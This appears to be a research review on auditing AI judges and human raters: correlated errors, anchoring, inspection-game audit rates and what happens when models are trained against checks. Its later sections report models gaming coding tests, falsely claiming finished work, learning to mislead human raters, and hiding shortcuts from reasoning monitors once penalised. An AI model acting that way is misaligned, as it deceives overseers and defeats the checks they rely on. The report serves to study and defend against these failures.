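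| AI accuracy | Items in dispute | AI right in a dispute | Disputes to review for each AI mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% | 42% | 1.7 |
| 87.7% | 27% | 63% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 22% | 82% | 5.6 |
| 99% | 20% | 96% | 25 |

The number of disputes falls slowly because human mistakes come to account for most of them, so finding each AI mistake takes more and more work. In every row, people still expose about four-fifths of the AI's mistakes, but that follows from assuming that people and the AI make mistakes independently. A strong model's remaining mistakes may well be ones that people make too.

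Recchia and colleagues used data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues to look for the source of people's advantage. There, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that questioning the model had helped. But on a test of factual knowledge, Recchia and colleagues found that conversations leading to correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for wrong answers, and that participants did best when they asked the model nothing. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

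They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad argument. It helps less as models learn more of what people know.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern even if their questioning helped. The pattern was also absent on questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read in full and so couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Still, despite their research, the freelancers in the later experiment answered about 73% to 74% of questions correctly, no better than GPT-4's 75%. They were not specialists, who might have done better.

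The adjudication studies can't show a trend over time because their tasks and raters differ so much, and some recent evidence goes against one. In CoworkerBench, after reviewers discussed their differences, they disagreed with the AI judge's verdicts on eight workdays. In each case, the judge had passed work that the reviewers failed. People can still catch a recent judge's mistakes, though on a given task this probably depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to check the work themselves.

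### Causes and remedies

Knowing who was right doesn't tell a developer what to fix. The studies suggest five common causes:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human slip | An annotator overlooks a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage | Correct the label, and have raters mark the text they relied on |
| Judge error | GPT-4o treats "police" and "security specialists" as the same | Change the judge or its instructions, then test it on new random items |
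| Unclear guideline | The rules don't say whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it | Settle the rule and regrade every item it affects |
| Scale mismatch | People can give a proof four points, but the judge can't | Use the same scale for both, then compare again |
| Missing information | One side knows that a patient has just left hospital and the other doesn't | Give both sides the same records and ask again |

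The examples of human slips and judge errors come from Thakur and colleagues. They suspect that annotators also relied on what they already knew about a topic, and marked a claim as supported because they believed it. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. Splitting each sentence into separate claims might help with both of the judge's problems, because it would have to find evidence for every claim.

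A change to a guideline should also apply to items on which the human raters and AI judges agreed, since both may have followed the same bad rule. Zhao and Liu traced 41% of the remaining disagreements in their study to unclear boundaries between extracts, 22% to borderline cases of a theme, and the other 37% to real differences of interpretation. Clearer definitions could settle many of the boundary and borderline cases, but a stricter rule might only hide the differences of interpretation.

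A developer could easily choose the wrong remedy for the disagreements in the proof-grading study. Human graders used the full scale from zero to seven, but the AI judges could give only zero, one, six or seven. A judge that assessed a proof as mostly right but incomplete had to round its score down to one or up to six, and six was a pass. Of the 45 proofs that only the AI judges passed, 32 had a human score of four or five. Telling the judges to be stricter might fail some of these, but it would also fail some good proofs, and the judges still couldn't give partial credit.

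GPT-5.5 used the same restricted scale, so its review couldn't correct the problem. When it failed one of these 45 proofs, as the humans had, it gave a zero or one, never a four or five, so its score was often far from theirs. Grayzel also did not give the judges the benchmark's marking scheme for each problem, which might have settled some disputes over technical points, such as which theorems a proof may cite.

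It can be hard to tell whether a rater lacked information or made a slip. In one triage case, most of the original clinicians saw no problem with an 87-year-old woman's weight of 72.05 kg. The agent found that she had left hospital the day before and had gained over 5 kg in about two days, a sign of fluid retention. It called the case urgent. One physician agreed, and the other called it an emergency.

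The clinicians' screens also showed 30-day trends and hospital history, so the clinicians may have had the important facts without noticing them. Their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, while the agent took about 95 seconds and consulted the records ten times on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that working from a prepared summary may have made the clinicians less likely to raise the alarm. A simple test would be to point out the weight gain and the hospital stay to the same clinicians, without mentioning the agent, and ask them to grade the reading again. If they changed their grades, a better summary might prevent similar disputes. If they didn't, the dispute would be about what counts as urgent.

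## Mistakes that humans and AI judges share

Adjudication can settle disputes between human raters and AI judges, but it can't find the errors they share, because nobody reviews items on which they agree. This is the main objection to checking only the disputed items, and how serious it is depends on how often raters and judges are wrong about the same items.

### Why fewer disputes can be bad news

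Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formulas for tasks with two possible labels:

share both get wrong = e_H × e_M + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

share disputed = e_H + e_M − 2 × share both get wrong

e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent, and if it is positive, the human and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same items.

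With the accuracies from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study (80.6% for the human majority and 87.7% for the AI), 1,000 items would divide as follows:

| Error correlation | Disputed items | Shared errors | AI mistakes exposed by a dispute | Wrong labels among agreed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 24 | 99 of 123 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 191 | 63 | 60 of 123 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 139 | 89 | 34 of 123 | 10.3% |
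| 0.76 (the maximum) | 71 | 123 | 0 of 123 | 13.2% |

Raising the correlation between human and AI errors from 0 to 0.3 doesn't change the accuracy of either judge, but it increases shared errors from 2.4% of items to 6.3%. Only half of the AI's mistakes then appear among the disputed items, down from four-fifths. Disputes also fall from about 27% of items to 19%, which could be mistaken for progress.

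The number of disputes doesn't show whether a judge is accurate or shares people's mistakes. Suppose people are right on 80.6% of items and dispute 20% of the judge's labels. The judge could be right on 99% of items, with errors independent of people's, in which case both would be wrong on 0.2% of items. The judge could also be right on 87.7%, with an error correlation of about 0.27, and both would then be wrong on nearly 6%. A careful review of 100 random items on which people and the judge agree would usually find no mistakes with the better judge and about seven with the worse one.

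Anyone who assumes that human raters and AI judges make mistakes independently will also trust their agreement too much. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who treats overlapping evidence from an AI as independent and therefore counts the shared part twice. In this model, the worker can be less accurate with the AI than alone.

### Audits of agreed items

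Researchers seem to review agreed items much less often than disputed ones. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers checked 46 records where AI models and human annotators disagreed, and found a few where both were wrong. They acknowledge that they don't know how often the annotators were wrong when the models agreed with them.

The clearest audit compares two AI judges rather than a human and an AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a false claim. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 4,529 of the tutors' replies and disagreed on 530. The authors reviewed all 530 and found that the tutor had given in on 520. They also reviewed 100 random replies on which the judges agreed. Two were unusable, and they changed 10 of the other 98 from a pass to a fail.

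The published figures imply that both judges passed about 3,890 replies. If 10.2% of those were failures, as in the sample of 98, both judges missed about 400, though a sample that small is compatible with anything from roughly 220 to 690. With those 400 included, the tutors' failure rate would be about 23%, not the published 14.1%. The disputed replies included many failures, but the replies both judges passed may have included almost as many.

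These may not all be clear mistakes. The authors ruled against the tutor in 98% of the disputes, so they may have been stricter than either judge. The GPT-5.2 judge did not fail any of the GPT-5.2 tutor's replies, so without the second judge and the audit, that tutor would have had no recorded failures.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, come closest to an audit of agreement between people and an AI. They collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe and whether a model is being deceptive. Every question has a reference answer, so they could count the questions that both people and the AI got wrong without a separate review.

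The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the questions, but if their errors were independent, this would be 13.0%. The most common human answer was right on only 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. The average correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41.

The 22% probably overstates what a review of disputes would miss in ordinary grading:

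- The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI models did poorly.
- On questions with more than two options, people and Sonnet could give different wrong answers, which would still show up as a dispute.
- The researchers accepted data sets with up to 10% wrong reference labels, so on some questions both may have been right.

The correlation also varies by task. On the 280 low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking study, the published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.10 between the AI's errors and those of a single unaided rater. So a developer has to measure it for each task.

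### Why AI judges err together

A second AI judge is usually a less independent check than a person. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and AI. In *CulturalRiddles*, two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

More accurate judges can share even more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for effective votes, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten less accurate judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

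Wrong reference labels may account for some of the 0.56 correlation, because every judge that answers a mislabeled item correctly appears to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge erred independently on 4% of the pairs, each would appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they ran this test on the ten weaker judges, which made far more real errors.

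Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. The choice mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judge configurations in that study were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

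Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. A shared tendency to label pairs as contradictions too readily accounted for just over half of the mistakes on these pairs. On 22 of the 51, the judges split between the two wrong labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

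### Shared tastes

AI judges may also agree because they all favor longer, better formatted or more fluent answers. Human raters share some of these preferences. In the Nikola Tesla example, the human raters and the AI judge all preferred the fuller but less accurate answer.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that scores alone can't separate quality from a taste that judges share. In their simplest model, each judge's score is:

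score = u × quality + v × surface appeal

The weights u and v differ from judge to judge. If quality and surface appeal vary independently and follow the same bell curve, swapping the names "quality" and "surface appeal" doesn't change the pattern of scores. So even with unlimited scores, a developer could not tell which of the two the judges were rewarding.

The VoirDire method gets the missing information from paired rewrites. A program or a language model changes an answer's length or formatting while trying to preserve its content, and the judges score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores should come from surface appeal. The method reduces the part of the scores that changed with the rewrites and gives less weight to judges whose scores changed a lot.

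On 12 data sets, Shin and Sala compared this method with the best existing way of combining judges on each one. It reduced the average scoring error by 7.4% and raised accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks by 2.2 percentage points. The largest improvements were 26.8% and 5.3 points, but on one data set an existing method was slightly better. In a separate test, adding formatting such as bold text and emoji moved the judges' plain average by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the corrected score by 0.3.

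The judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to stronger ones. The method also depends on someone suspecting the right kind of bias and on rewrites that leave the quality unchanged. A developer could show the same pairs to human raters, with each person seeing only one version, to find out whether people share the bias.

### What adding judges can and can't fix

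Averaging several judges' scores removes their individual quirks but keeps what they have in common. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, five AI judges and three people rated the same 1,182 answers in Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the AI judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, and so did the people's. The average correlation between an AI judge and a person was only 0.21, so the AI judges consistently weighed something differently from the people.

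The researchers then averaged the judges' scores and compared the result with the average of two people. They held out the third person as a benchmark. The paper reports angles, which the table converts to approximate correlations:

| What they rated | One AI judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited similar judges (estimate) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the answer did its task | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
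| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Adding AI judges clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from the first few. On task performance, which had the most checkable criteria, the average of five AI judges beat a single person. On the other two measures, even an unlimited number of AI judges would fall just short of one person, though this estimate extrapolates from only five. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants to know what people think would gain more from adding a second person than a sixth AI judge.

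Telling a model to think differently from people doesn't reliably make its errors independent of theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI prediction errors were positively correlated, especially strongly on a forecasting benchmark. The researchers asked models to correct likely human errors, argue against a human's reasoning or rely on different information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

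### When the rater copies the AI

The formulas measure disputes between two separate opinions. A rater who sees the AI's verdict first may no longer have one. Take the 1,000 items with independent errors, and suppose that raters adopt the AI's verdict in 60% of the disputes, whoever is right:

| | Rating alone | Verdict shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 80.6% | 84.9% |
| Disputed items | 269 | 108 |
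| AI mistakes exposed | 99 | 40 |
| Shared errors | 24 | 83 |

The raters become more accurate and agree with the AI more often, but they expose fewer than half as many of its mistakes.

Human raters can repeat an AI judge's mistakes when they see its labels first. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Overworked raters may approve the AI's labels without checking them. If a developer then uses their "corrections" to improve the judge, the judge is trained to repeat its own mistakes.

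Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of questions that both the raters and Sonnet got wrong therefore rose from 22% to about 28%. The researchers did not design this comparison to establish cause and effect, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change.

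A rater may also let an AI do the rating. If one in five of the rater's labels came from the AI judge, disputes among the 1,000 items would fall from 269 to 215 and shared errors would rise from 24 to 44. Nobody could tell this from the labels alone, and there is little direct evidence of how often raters do this.

Shi and colleagues also tested a version of Xu and colleagues' subtask method. Gemini answered the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On one set of questions about culture, it answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. Across all the data sets, human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions that Gemini got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

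The remedy for anchoring is to have the rater commit to a label before seeing the AI's verdict, and then decide whether to change it. The developer uses the original label to measure the judge and can use the revised one as the final answer. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled sentences before anyone considered the AI's labels. They received about twice as many disputed items as agreed ones, and a senior expert then checked some of the disputes and a random selection of their work. The study did not test how seeing the AI's labels first would have affected the annotators.

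When reviewers do see the AI's work first, their agreement should be described more modestly. In *HOLogicBench* (2026), a reviewer who could see AI-assisted annotations of 64 outputs agreed with the annotations for 57 of the outputs on whether there was a definite error. The paper reports this as agreement with the annotations, not as their accuracy.

Rating first is hard because people have to apply complicated criteria to long answers without help. The New Hampshire post suggests having experts decide which facts a good answer must contain and letting an AI look for them. Rating first also doesn't prevent raters from consulting an AI of their own. To detect this, a developer could mix in items that the AI judge is known to get wrong. Raters working alone should get a fair number of these right, while raters who copy the judge would get almost none.

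### A check that doesn't read the conversation

People and AI judges often grade from the same text, and a polite, fluent transcript can mislead both. A check based on different information may catch what they miss. In Im's customer-service test, a simple rule that needed no AI model compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent had made one.

The rule caught all 11 confirmed forbidden changes. The original AI judge had passed 10 or 11 of them, and a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had passed six. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the airline's or shop's policy, it caught all 11, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. The rule marked only two of those as failures.

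The rule's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the annotators objected to it and the task called for no change, and the rule checks that second condition. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had wrongly made, or wrongly failed to make, a change. The rule caught 24 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. The rule's 24 included the six forbidden changes that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, so together they would have caught at least 40.

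In 25 of the 29 cases the rule missed, the task called for a change, but the agent got it wrong or made it at the wrong time. Applying the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a change should happen. The benchmark included this information, but in a live service someone would have to specify it for each type of request.

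## What happens when a model is optimised against the check

A count of shared errors may no longer apply once a developer trains the model to satisfy the same human raters and AI judge, because training changes the mix of errors. The errors that remain can be mainly those that neither the raters nor the judge notices. Flags can also pile up faster than people can review them. If the developer trains the judge to agree with people, the disputes can disappear while the mistakes remain.

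### Which errors survive training

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. The human rater and the AI judge pass every correct answer, and each notices some of the wrong ones. Training then removes 90% of the errors that cost the model reward and leaves the others alone:

| Who notices the error | Before training | After training, judge alone gives the reward | After training, reward only if both pass |
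|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the human | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Only the judge | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All errors | 200 | 74 | 38 |
| Disputed items | 80 | 44 | 8 |

When the judge alone gives the reward, the 40 errors that fool only the judge remain, but all of them appear among the disputed items, so reviewing disputes works well. When an answer earns reward only if both raters pass it, the model makes 38 errors instead of 74. But neither rater notices 20 of those 38 (53%), compared with 10% of errors before training.

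This can happen even if the model has no hidden aim, because training reinforces whatever the raters pass. The example's fixed count of 20 unnoticed errors is optimistic, because training could add more if such errors are easier to produce than correct answers.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Its main concern is tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how far an experiment bears on the safety of the next model. Approval is a poor guide to correctness on these tasks, so training for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases.

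They argue for this without running an experiment, and the mistakes they cite from real models are ones that testers caught. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). We can't tell from rates like these how many mistakes the testers missed. The argument is also much weaker where a check is reliable.

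### More approval, little more accuracy

In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models either to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, or to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

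| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three.

The programming reward is especially relevant to AI judges. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, about 34 on average. Human ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test score, almost as high as between two people's ratings (0.63), but only 0.49 with true correctness. An automatic score can therefore agree with people nearly as well as they agree with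 one another and still reward work with faults that people overlook.

The story results are much less reliable than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the reward model was never given the story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The model being trained was given only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Under those conditions, training could hardly improve accuracy, but it could still make the arguments more persuasive.

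Chandna and colleagues then gave both models enough of the story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which suggests it was fragile.

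They repeated only one of the three experiments and collected no new human ratings. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems had been cut short, but did not rerun the programming experiment. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute the evidence for how large the effect is in ordinary training. Their results suggest that before using a judge's score as a reward, a developer should make sure that both the judge and the model have the information needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

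### When flags swamp the reviewers

A check can also fail because it flags more items than people can read, even if nobody has trained a model against it. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this at MagicSchool AI, which makes software for schools. The company uses AI judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or unearned praise. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second AI model did not confirm 94% of the reported failures.

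A supplier once upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could be sure that the judge, not the product, had changed.

These flags compete for reviewers' time just as disputes between a person and a judge do. If one output in 1,000 has a serious failure, a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs will raise about 11 flags per 1,000 outputs, ten of them false.

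Rohlfs and colleagues chose a suitable model for each of 21 judges, rewrote the rubrics so that only clear and serious cases would fail, and ran many of the judges up to five times per item. An output entered the main queue only if the judge failed it on every run. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were real failures, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%.

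The cost is harder to measure. Requiring every run to fail an item removes false alarms, but it also removes real failures that the judge recognises only some of the time:

| Chance that one run fails the item | Chance that five independent runs all fail it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.03% |

Runs of the same model are rarely independent, so the real losses would be smaller. The company records split verdicts at a lower priority, so reviewers can still find them. But the panel stops at the first pass, so if an item passes on the first run, reviewers can't see that later runs might have failed it. The new rubrics also tell some judges to pass anything that is a judgement call, which would hide many of the items that people dispute among themselves.

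To check for such losses, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the revised judges caught all of them. This is good evidence about blatant failures but weak evidence about moderate ones. Some judges also had very few examples, and a judge that caught 12 out of 12 could still miss about a quarter of such cases.

The rise from 24 real failures to 43 may also be partly an artefact. The team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original 4,002 flags but reviewed all 88 later ones by hand. Some judges also received stricter instructions about priority failures, which could have produced new correct flags. The team measured precision on the same test cases it used to tune the judges, so the judges could perform worse on new cases.

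A random sample of the roughly 3,900 discarded flags would help. If reviewers read 100 of them and found no real failures, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the discarded flags were real failures. But 3% of 3,900 is about 117, more than the 43 failures in the new queue, so even a sample of 100 with no failures would leave considerable doubt.

### Training the disputes away

The dispute rate is a clear example of Goodhart's law, because it stops being a good measure once a developer treats it as a score to minimise, as some may be tempted to do.

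If the human and the judge are each right on 80 of the 160 disputed items in the report's first table, and all the agreed labels are correct, the judge is right on 92% of all items. Suppose the developer then trains the judge until it always gives the human's label. Disputes fall to zero and kappa rises to 1, but the judge's accuracy is still 92%, because training has corrected 80 of its mistakes and added 80 that it now shares with the human. Paying raters to agree with the judge could do the same damage by leading them to adopt its mistakes.

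If the human had been right on all 160 disputes, the same training would have made the judge perfect. Adjudicating the disputes first and training the judge on the settled labels is therefore safer, although it requires 160 careful reviews.

Google found a similar problem with a different signal. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

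- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

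Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and written reasoning differs from a dispute between raters. But in both cases, training against the signal can remove it while the underlying behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

### How often an inspector has to look

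Game theorists have studied a related problem since the Cold War, when governments wanted to monitor arms-control agreements with few inspections. In an inspection game, one player can comply or violate a rule, and an inspector with limited resources decides when to look. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, set out a simple version. A violator gains l if the inspector doesn't catch them and pays a fine f if the inspector does. The inspector checks with probability q, and a check detects a violation with probability λ. So:

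expected gain from violating = (1 − qλ) × l − qλ × f

Violating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which gives the lowest sufficient audit rate:

q = l / [λ × (l + f)]

Suppose that a human rater can save $20 of effort by copying the AI judge's labels for a batch instead of reading the items. A rater who is caught loses that $20 and pays a $180 penalty, a total of $200. If an audit detects copying 80% of the time, the rater breaks even when the developer audits 20 / (0.8 × 200), or 12.5%, of batches, so the developer should audit slightly more than that.

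| Chance that an audit detects the violation | Lowest sufficient audit rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | No rate is enough |

In this example, a larger penalty could make up for poor detection, but only if the inspector keeps inspecting. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite Tsebelis's argument that harsher penalties may not reduce violations, because the inspector responds by checking less often. A developer could make the same mistake by cutting back on audits because they find nothing.

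One solution is for the inspector to commit to an inspection rate in advance, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) applies this to an inspector with only a few inspections to spread over many periods. With ten periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the violator's gain, the best schedule gives each of the first nine periods a 1-in-11 chance of inspection and the last a 2-in-11 chance. If the inspector commits to it, the other player complies until the inspection is used, after which nothing prevents a violation. An audit budget that visibly runs out halfway through the month has the same weakness.

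### Where the game doesn't fit AI systems

The formula assumes a player who knows the odds and chooses accordingly. Human raters may come close to this, but an AI model need not calculate anything. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a population whose members copy strategies that have worked better for others. Violations become less common in that population if their average payoff is lower than that of compliance. Reinforcement learning is closer to this copying, since it strengthens behaviour that received more reward, so the formula's threshold could still be a rough guide.

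A more serious problem is that the formula treats λ as fixed. An audit can discourage violations during training only if its findings lower the model's reward. But training then also favours violations that the audit misses, which lowers λ. If λ fell from 80% to 20% in the example above, the required audit rate would rise from 12.5% to 50%. The developer would also find it hard to notice the fall in λ, because fewer detected violations would look like better behaviour.

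If the findings don't affect training, the audit doesn't penalise the model, so the formula's deterrent no longer applies. A developer can still use the findings to decide what to fix or whether to withdraw the model. No audit rate can deter a mistake that the model has no way of avoiding.

The game also ensures that violations bring no net gain on average, but some may still happen. If an output could do serious harm the first time, a developer needs a safeguard that acts before release.

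Finally, the player must not be able to predict which items the inspector will check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a research agent could reveal a test through something as simple as a file name. Drawing the audit sample from ordinary work after the model has finished it avoids that problem, because nothing set the sampled items apart when the model produced them.

### Defences and what they cost

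Auditing a random sample of all items, including agreed ones, is the most direct defence against errors that neither rater notices. The last column of the opening table had 20 such errors in 1,000 answers. A random sample of 150 answers from a large pool with that error rate would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the reviewer recognised only half of these errors, the sample would need to be about twice as large. Repeating the ordinary human rating would probably find very few of them, so the audit needs more time, more expertise or different evidence, such as the database records that Im's rule used.

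Keeping some raters out of training preserves their value as a check, but the developer gives up what the model would have learned from them. In the opening table, leaving the human out of the reward led to 36 more errors after training, but the human could still catch 40 of the 60 errors that the judge passed. A developer could correct those 40 answers by hand, though using them for more training would start to weaken the human check too.

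Using one AI judge for training and another for checking is cheaper, but the separation is weaker because AI judges share many of their errors. Developers can also undermine it without feeding the second judge's scores into training. If they try 20 versions of a model and keep the one the checking judge scores highest, they are still optimising against that judge. It is better to use the checking judge rarely and save some human-labelled items for the final decision.

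A limit on queue size keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but the developer must decide which disputes to leave out. Suppose 400 disputes arrive each week and people can review 100. A reasonable compromise is to review the 70 that look most serious and 30 chosen at random from the rest, provided the developer weights the results when estimating rates. The developer should also record how many disputes went unread, because a full queue of 100 looks the same whether 100 or 1,000 disputes arrived.

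Tracking the dispute rate over time takes little extra work if people are already labelling a regular random sample, but the rate alone doesn't show why it changed. It may fall because the model improved, because the judge learned to copy people's mistakes, or because raters began to copy the judge. It may also jump when a supplier changes the judge, as the pass rate did at MagicSchool. Regrading a fixed set of old outputs after every update would identify that last cause, since any change in those grades must come from the judge.

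Even a careful audit can mislead a developer who looks only at the overall error rate. In the last column of the opening table, disputes fell by 90% and errors by 81%, but the share of errors that both raters had passed rose from 10% to 53%. An audit of 300 answers that caught every error would find about 60 before training and 11 afterwards, and both raters would have missed about six of them each time. Eleven errors are too few to estimate that share precisely, but enough to show that the disputed items no longer contain most of the model's mistakes.
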